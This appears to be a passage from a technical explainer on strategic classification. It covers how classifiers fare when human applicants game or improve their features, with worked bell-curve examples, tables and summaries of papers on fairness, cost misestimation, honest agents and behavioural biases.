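Suppose half of the agents in the bell-curve example have $c = 1$ per unit moved and can move a distance of 1, and the other half have $c = 2$ and can move only 0.5. The two halves are equally qualified. The learner has to publish one cut-off for everyone, and the most accurate is 0.75.

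| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Good agents who get in | 89.4% | 77.3% |
| Bad agents who get in | 22.7% | 10.6% |
| Accuracy | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Social burden | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The classifier's mistakes favour the group with lower costs. It is equally accurate for both groups, so the worst-group error rate used in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* would not reveal the difference.

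That paper also summarises two theoretical results from 2019 that match this example. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan showed that a classifier chosen for accuracy can mistakenly accept unqualified members of an advantaged group and reject qualified members of a disadvantaged one. Milli and colleagues showed that the gap in social burden between two groups grows as the classifier becomes more robust to manipulation. In the example, a non-strategic cut-off of 0 gives the two groups burdens of 0.08 and 0.17. The strategy-aware cut-off widens the gap from 0.08 to 0.29.

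Separate cut-offs of 1 and 0.5 would remove the inequality in this example. Both groups would have an accuracy of 84.1% and a burden of 0.40, and 84.1% of the good agents in each would be accepted. But the learner would have to know which group each applicant belongs to and be allowed to use that information. The classifiers in *Minimax Group Fairness* don't take group membership as an input.

### Giving up a little accuracy

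Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that a learner can lower the burden without giving up much accuracy, because many classifiers are nearly as accurate as the best one and they treat applicants very differently. They add a penalty to the training loss, with a multiplier that sets how much it counts. They try three penalties:

- **Utility.** The penalty falls as applicants' average gain after costs rises.
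- **Social burden.** The penalty is the total cost that good applicants must incur to be accepted.
- **Recourse.** The penalty counts applicants who are rejected and can't reverse the decision by an affordable change. It makes no distinction between good and bad applicants.

On the credit data, mild versions of all three penalties brought a large improvement for applicants with little or no loss of accuracy. Stronger versions reduced accuracy more.

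In the bell-curve table, lowering the cut-off from 1 to 0.75 reduces the burden by 28% and accuracy by only 0.7 points. When accuracy is near its best value, it hardly changes with the cut-off, because the agents who newly get in include almost as many good ones as bad ones. The burden decreases steadily as the cut-off falls, but lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0 reduces accuracy by 7.3 points.

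This reply works only if some classifiers near the best one are almost as accurate. Levanon and Rosenfeld give an example in which none are. Good agents sit just above 0 on a single feature and bad agents just below it, acceptance is worth 2, and the cost of moving equals the distance moved. To keep the bad agents out, the learner needs a cut-off of about 2, and reaching it costs the good agents almost as much as acceptance is worth. With a lower cut-off, everyone gets in. No penalty can help the good agents here without destroying the classifier's accuracy.

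A learner that cares only about accuracy also gains nothing by adding a penalty. Levanon and Rosenfeld present the choice as one for a "social planner" who weighs the learner's interests against the applicants'. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, a regulator limits what the learner may hide, but the learner still trains for accuracy.

Sometimes the learner can bear part of the cost of closing the gap by changing how much manipulation costs. A bank that issues credit cards, for instance, influences how easily its loan applicants can get extra ones. Levanon and Rosenfeld test this on the synthetic example from the first section, where agents could trade one feature for another at almost no cost and the best linear classifier reached 72% accuracy. When the learner could also adjust the cost function within set limits, accuracy rose to 97%, close to the 100% possible under the best cost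 function. The 97% doesn't account for what such a change would cost the bank.

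## When the assumptions about agents are wrong

In most of the tests so far, simulated agents behaved as the strategy-aware learner assumed. Real agents may move more or less than assumed, stay honest, misread the rule, or improve instead of gaming it. The two bell curves show how much the simplest of these errors hurts the learner's performance.

### Expecting too much or too little manipulation

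Suppose agents can move a distance $m$ but the learner believes that they can move $\hat m$. The learner publishes a cut-off of $\hat m$, and everyone with a true feature above $\hat m - m$ gets in. The accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(1 + \hat m - m) + \Phi(1 - \hat m + m)\big].$$

Changing the sign of $\hat m - m$ only swaps the two terms, so accuracy depends on the size of the error, not its direction. A non-strategic learner has $\hat m = 0$, so its error has size $m$. A learner that expects twice the actual movement has an error of the same size and does exactly as badly. The next table assumes a true cost of 1 per unit, so $m = 1$.

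| Assumed cost per unit | Expected move, $\hat m$ | Good agents who get in | Bad agents who get in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high to move (non-strategic) | 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 81.2% |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 81.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 73.9% |
| 0.33 | 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 57.9% |

A learner who overestimates the cost by any amount still does better than one who ignores manipulation, but a learner who assumes less than half the true cost does worse than one who ignores it. The same thing happened in an earlier example, where the cost-only classifier did worse than the non-strategic one once $\beta$ exceeded $\alpha/2$, because it then corrected for more than twice the actual displacement.

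Overestimating and underestimating movement by the same amount lower accuracy equally in this example because the two classes are equally large and have the same bell shape. Suppose instead that only 20% of agents are good. The best cut-off on honest data is then 0.69, and a learner who knows that $m = 1$ raises it to 1.69 and is right 88.8% of the time. Ignoring manipulation lowers accuracy to 78.6%, but expecting a move of 2 lowers it only to 84.6%, because there are few good agents to reject by mistake. If 80% of agents are good, ignoring manipulation gives 84.6% and expecting a move of 2 gives 78.6%. Even without this symmetry, only the difference between expected and actual movement matters, as long as all agents can move equally far.

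### Guessing the wrong cost

Levanon and Rosenfeld tested a learner with the wrong estimate of agents' cost of moving. The synthetic data had two groups centred at $-0.6$ and $0.6$ on one feature, each with a variance of 0.1. The true cost was 0.5 times the squared distance moved, but the learner's estimate was 2 times the squared distance. Acceptance was worth 2, so agents could move up to a distance of 2, while the learner's estimate implied a maximum of 1. A second learner trained for the worst case over all cost multipliers from 0.3 to 3.7.

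The calculated column below uses the same formula as the bell-curve example, with the worst-case learner's cut-off assumed to be halfway between the longest and shortest moves in the range.

| Cost used in training | Cut-off | Calculated accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate | 1 | 55% | 74% |
| Worst case over a range | 1.66 | 90% | 91% |
| True cost | 2 | 97% | about 100% |

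The reported 74% is well above the calculated figure, probably because Levanon and Rosenfeld's simulated agents maximise a smooth version of the decision. As an earlier example showed, such agents may leave their data unchanged when the cut-off is far away, so the classifier accepts fewer bad agents.

The test favours worst-case training because the true cost was near the low end of the range. If the original estimate had been right, the worst-case cut-off of 1.66 would have given 71% accuracy, against 97% for the learner who trusted the estimate. Across the whole range, worst-case training guarantees only 58% accuracy.

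Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that even a tiny error in the assumed cost of manipulation can make a classifier very inaccurate. For any two different costs of the kind they study and any $\varepsilon$ up to one half, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under the first cost has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ under the second, and a classifier that is perfect under the second has an error rate of $1-\varepsilon$ under the first.

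An example with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose good agents have a true feature of 0, bad agents have $-0.005$, and everyone can move their feature by up to 1. A learner who believes that agents can move 1.01 needs a cut-off above 1.005 to reject the bad agents. Nobody can reach that cut-off, so the classifier rejects everyone. A learner who believes that agents can move 0.99 sets the cut-off at 0.99 or lower so that good agents can reach it, but bad agents can reach it too, and the classifier accepts everyone. The first classifier's error rate is the share of good agents, and the second's is the share of bad agents.

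The construction works only when the gap between the classes is smaller than the error in the expected movement. On less contrived data, accuracy falls gradually, as in the table at the start of this section. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's version of the formula for two normal classes shows that a cost error of a given size changes the expected movement far more when the true cost is low, because movement is inversely related to cost. If the true cost per unit is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2, it expects a move of 5 instead of 10. If the true cost is 2 and the learner assumes 2.1, it expects 0.48 instead of 0.5.

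Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld point out that deliberately assuming a low cost, to prepare for heavy manipulation, also fails because some manipulation is useful. Good agents just below the cut-off correct the classifier's mistakes by moving above it, and a cut-off that is too high shuts them out.

Their remedy is to choose a set of plausible costs and minimise the highest loss that any of them could cause. Two facts make this practical:

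- A cost affects the strategic hinge loss, described earlier, only through the largest rise in score that agents can afford. The learner can therefore search over one number instead of over whole cost functions. Each agent's loss is a convex function of this number, so the average loss is highest at one end of the range.
- The loss isn't convex in the weights, because a larger affordable rise lowers the loss on good agents. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty equal to the affordable rise multiplied by at least the share of good agents, which cancels this effect. Training then converges on the best worst-case classifier for the penalised loss.

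The resulting guarantee still holds if the true cost changes after deployment, as long as it stays within the set. But a wider set gives a weaker guarantee. In the bell-curve example, a learner who knows only that $m$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 can publish a cut-off of 1 and guarantee 81.2% accuracy. If $m$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the same cut-off guarantees 73.9%. If $m$ may lie anywhere from 0 to 4, the best cut-off is 2, which guarantees 57.9%.

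### Costs that depend on last year's classifier

An accurate cost estimate can become outdated within a year. When US colleges made admissions tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* models a university that chooses a classifier in each of two years. The university knows the first year's costs, but the weights in its first classifier affect the range of possible costs in the second year. At the start of the second year, it learns the actual costs and trains again.

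The test data combine real distributions of SAT scores and extracurricular activities with simulated labels and costs. Both learners account for manipulation, but only one accounts for how its first classifier affects later costs. The figures are averages over test samples of 100 applicants.

| | Considers later costs | Ignores later costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
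| Wrong decisions, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Applicants who manipulate, first year | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Applicants who manipulate, second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The first learner makes about one fewer correct decision in the first year and about 16 fewer wrong ones in the second. It chooses weights that make later manipulation harder, so the second-year improvement comes more from influencing how hard manipulation is than from better predicting that difficulty.

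The model assumes that influence, and makes it depend on the size of the weights as well as their balance. Halving both weights changes no decision, because agents in this model want only acceptance. But with the weights that generate the labels, 0.85 for the SAT and 0.15 for activities, halving them raises the lowest possible second-year cost of SAT preparation from 47% of its first-year level to 75%. In practice, tutors would not charge different prices under two rules that admit the same students. The hinge loss keeps the weights from shrinking too far, but part of the measured gain may still come from their size rather than the balance between the two features.

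### Moves that the learner thinks are possible

Agents may also be unable to make the moves that the learner expects. In Levanon and Rosenfeld's example, agents have two features and can move only along the curve $x_2 = -x_1^2$. They are good if $x_1$ is positive. To go from $x_1 = -2$ to 0, an agent also has to raise $x_2$ from $-4$ to 0, so the move is more than twice as long as the change in $x_1$ alone.

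The non-strategic classifier was right 89% of the time. A strategy-aware classifier trained on the assumption that agents could move freely was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A third classifier, trained by estimating the shape of the curve from the data and letting simulated agents move only along its tangents, was right 98% of the time.

The comparison shows that a strategy-aware classifier can do far worse than one that ignores manipulation (52% accuracy against 89%), but the size of the gap is hard to explain. If the cost is the plain squared distance, agents can move about 1.4. A non-strategic cut-off at $x_1 = 0$ then wrongly admits the 10% of agents with $x_1$ between $-1$ and 0, which fits the reported 89%. A cut-off raised to 1.4 would wrongly reject good agents with $x_1$ below about 0.84, but would still be right about 92% of the time. Something besides an overly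 cautious cut-off must therefore have caused the fall to 52%, perhaps a problem in training.

### Agents who stay honest

Suppose that a share $q$ of good agents and the same share of bad agents are honest and never manipulate, perhaps because they don't know the rule or object to gaming it. In the bell-curve example at $c = 1$, the cut-off of 1 correctly classifies 84.1% of manipulators and 73.9% of honest agents. The cut-off of 0 correctly classifies 73.9% of manipulators and 84.1% of honest agents.

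| Share of honest agents, $q$ | Cut-off 0 (non-strategic) | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1 (strategy-aware) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.9% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| 25% | 76.4% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| 75% | 81.6% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
| 100% | 84.1% | 81.2% | 73.9% |

As in the books example, the strategy-aware cut-off beats the non-strategic one only if fewer than half of the agents are honest. This threshold of one half depends on symmetry, like the earlier result about over- and underestimates. If 20% of agents are good, the strategy-aware cut-off is better when fewer than 71% of agents are honest. If 80% are good, it is better only when fewer than 29% are honest.

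A learner who doesn't know $q$ can choose the middle cut-off, which is right 81.2% of the time whatever $q$ is. This compromise works only when agents can't move far. If manipulators can move by 3, the middle cut-off of 1.5 is right for 65.1% of each kind of agent. With equal numbers of each kind, either outer cut-off is right 67.6% of the time, because it is mostly right for one kind.

In the table, the accuracy of each fixed cut-off changes linearly with $q$ because it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers. The same holds for any classifier when agents don't affect one another. This fits the reproduction study by Kolkman and colleagues, in which linear models lost accuracy in proportion to the number of honest users. The recurrent network may have stayed accurate because firms could alter only their latest accounts. If the earlier accounts are enough to classify most firms, accuracy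 depends little on which firms manipulate.

### Agents who misread the rule

Some agents try to manipulate but don't know exactly what the classifier rewards. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a firm that trains a strategy-aware classifier and then keeps it secret, so users have to estimate it. The paper shows that strategic behaviour can turn small errors in the users' estimate into large errors for the firm.

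In the bell-curve example at $c = 1$, suppose the secret cut-off is 1 and everyone believes it is 0.9. On honest data, the two cut-offs would classify only 2.3% of agents differently. But every agent who manipulates moves only to 0.9 and is rejected. The 24% of agents whose true feature is between 0 and 1 are all rejected, though they would have been accepted if they had known the cut-off. Accuracy falls from 84.1% to 73.9%, which is what the same cut-off would achieve if nobody manipulated.

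If everyone believes instead that the cut-off is 1.1, accuracy hardly changes, at 84.0%. Agents who manipulate change their feature slightly more than they need to, and only those with a true feature between 0 and 0.1 give up when they could have passed. Secrecy therefore hurts the learner most when agents are a little too optimistic. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, a learner can gain accuracy by releasing true but incomplete information, if it helps qualified agents pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same.

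Even agents who have been told the weights may misjudge them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which people responding to a scoring rule tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias was stronger with more features or more unequal weights.

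Suppose the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the bar is 0.5, and agents believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Each agent makes the smallest change that it thinks will reach the bar.

- An agent with features of 0.2 and 0.7 has a true score of 0.30 but believes that it has 0.40. It moves to a true score of 0.41 and is rejected, so its effort is wasted.
- An agent with features of 0.4 and 0.1 has a true score of 0.34 but believes that it has 0.28. It reaches a true score of 0.58 and gets in, after moving over 50% further than necessary.

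Other agents give up although they could have passed, or change their features although the classifier would have accepted them anyway.

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that agents who game a classifier poorly can help or hurt the learner, depending on who makes which mistake. If the agents who fall short are mostly bad, the classifier becomes more accurate. But if good agents fall short while bad ones overshoot and get in, the learner would be better off with agents who understood the rule perfectly.

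*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) suggests building such mistakes into training by adding random noise to the point each agent aims for, so agents no longer all stop exactly at the threshold. With the same limit on what agents will spend, the best threshold is then lower than under perfect responses, so a learner who assumes perfect responses sets it too high.

### Agents who fear losses and overrate small chances

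Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, take their model of agents from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. It departs from the standard model in three ways:

- **Loss aversion.** Agents count losses, including the cost of manipulating, 2.25 times as heavily as gains.
- **Distorted probabilities.** They overrate small chances and underrate large ones. With the paper's default setting, an agent treats a 5% chance of acceptance as 11% and an 80% chance as 68%.
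- **Reference points.** They judge a result against a rough estimate of their current prospects, rounded to steps such as 20%, 40% and 60%.

These biases can lead to two kinds of mistake. *Over-defence* means raising the threshold to counter manipulation that doesn't happen, so that good agents are rejected. *Under-defence* means preparing for less manipulation than occurs, so that bad agents are accepted. In the bell-curve example, over-defence occurs when $\hat m > m$ and under-defence when $\hat m < m$.

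Loss aversion alone can make the non-strategic classifier the better choice. If agents count a cost of 1 per unit as 2.25, they move at most 0.44 instead of 1. A learner that assumes rational agents still sets its cut-off at 1 and is right 80.6% of the time, while the non-strategic cut-off of 0 is right 81.8% of the time.

Lv and colleagues attribute under-defence to agents who go further past the boundary than rational ones would. With a linear classifier, this can't be the whole explanation, because an agent who reaches the boundary is accepted whether or not it goes further. The harm has to come from bad agents who would stay put if they were rational but move anyway, for instance because they overrate their chances.

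Two logistic regression classifiers, one that assumed rational agents and one that assumed biased agents, were tested on simulated agents using five public datasets and one synthetic one. The first classifier was 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate on biased agents than on rational ones. On the Adult census data, its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 72.4%, but was 74.3% when a fifth of the agents were rational. The second classifier was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the first on biased agents, and between 3.2 points less accurate and 1 point more accurate on rational agents.

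The test favours the second classifier, since the simulated agents have the same biases that its learner assumed. The main comparison also leaves out a non-strategic classifier, so it doesn't show whether preparing for rational agents was still better than ignoring manipulation. In a separate test, Lv and colleagues removed one of the three biases from the learner's model at a time. Each removal lowered accuracy from 78.9% to between 77.5% and 77.8%. A learner may therefore not need an exact psychological model as long as it captures most of the departure from rational behaviour.

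### Agents who really improve

Another assumption that can be wrong is that an agent's label stays fixed when its features change. Some agents become better students or safer borrowers while trying to meet the classifier's threshold. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that an agent who moves to new features has the same chance of a good label as agents who had those features from the start. The model does not separate improvement from gaming. An agent moves to be accepted, and its chance of a good label rises as a side effect.

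In the bell-curve example, an agent with feature $x$ is good with probability $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, so one that moves to a cut-off of 0 has a 50% chance of being good, and one that moves to a cut-off of 1 has an 88% chance. With $m = 1$, the accuracies are as follows.

| Published cut-off | If moving never changes the label | If moving changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-strategic) | 73.9% | 79.0% |
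| 0.5 | 81.2% | 86.8% |
| 0.85 | 83.9% | 88.4% |
| 1 (strategy-aware) | 84.1% | 88.1% |

The best cut-off is now about 0.85, slightly lower than before. The strategy-aware cut-off, computed as if improvement were gaming, loses only 0.3 points, while the non-strategic one, computed as if people didn't respond, loses more than 9. The paper proves that, with one feature, the best cut-off always lies between these two if the chance of a good label rises with the feature.

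The paper also proves that the best strategy-aware classifier makes no more errors than the best non-strategic one when labels improve in this way. The proof covers linear classifiers when each feature has its own cost per unit and the chance of a good label never falls as a weighted sum of the features rises. The paper therefore favors the strategy-aware classifier when the learner can't find out how labels respond.

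The experiments mostly agree. The paper estimated the chance of a good label with logistic regression, then used the estimate to simulate what happened to agents who moved. The table gives the error rates for three linear classifiers.

| Data | Non-strategic | Strategy-aware, labels fixed | Trained to expect improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 62.4% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| HELOC (home credit) | 38.9% | 32.5% | 22.0% |
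| ACS Income (census incomes) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 6.4% |
| Synthetic | 36.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| Law School | 5.3% | 30.1% | 4.7% |

On the Adult data, 1,168 agents moved in response to the non-strategic classifier, but only 153 of them changed from a bad label to a good one. The strategy-aware classifier made 197 agents move, and 128 of them improved. Its threshold is higher, so fewer agents try to reach it, and those who do must change more.

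A higher bar can also discourage people who would have improved their qualifications. On the ACS data, 725 agents improved under the strategy-aware classifier, compared with 1,330 under the non-strategic one, even though the strategy-aware classifier had half the error rate. Under the classifier trained to expect improvement, 2,310 agents improved.

The theorem compares the best possible classifiers, not the ones that training finds, so the Law School result doesn't contradict it. The Law School data has very unequal numbers of good and bad labels, and the paper uses class weights to compensate. In a separate chart of error against sample size, the two classifiers do about equally well on the same data, so the 30.1% may come from how this one classifier was trained.
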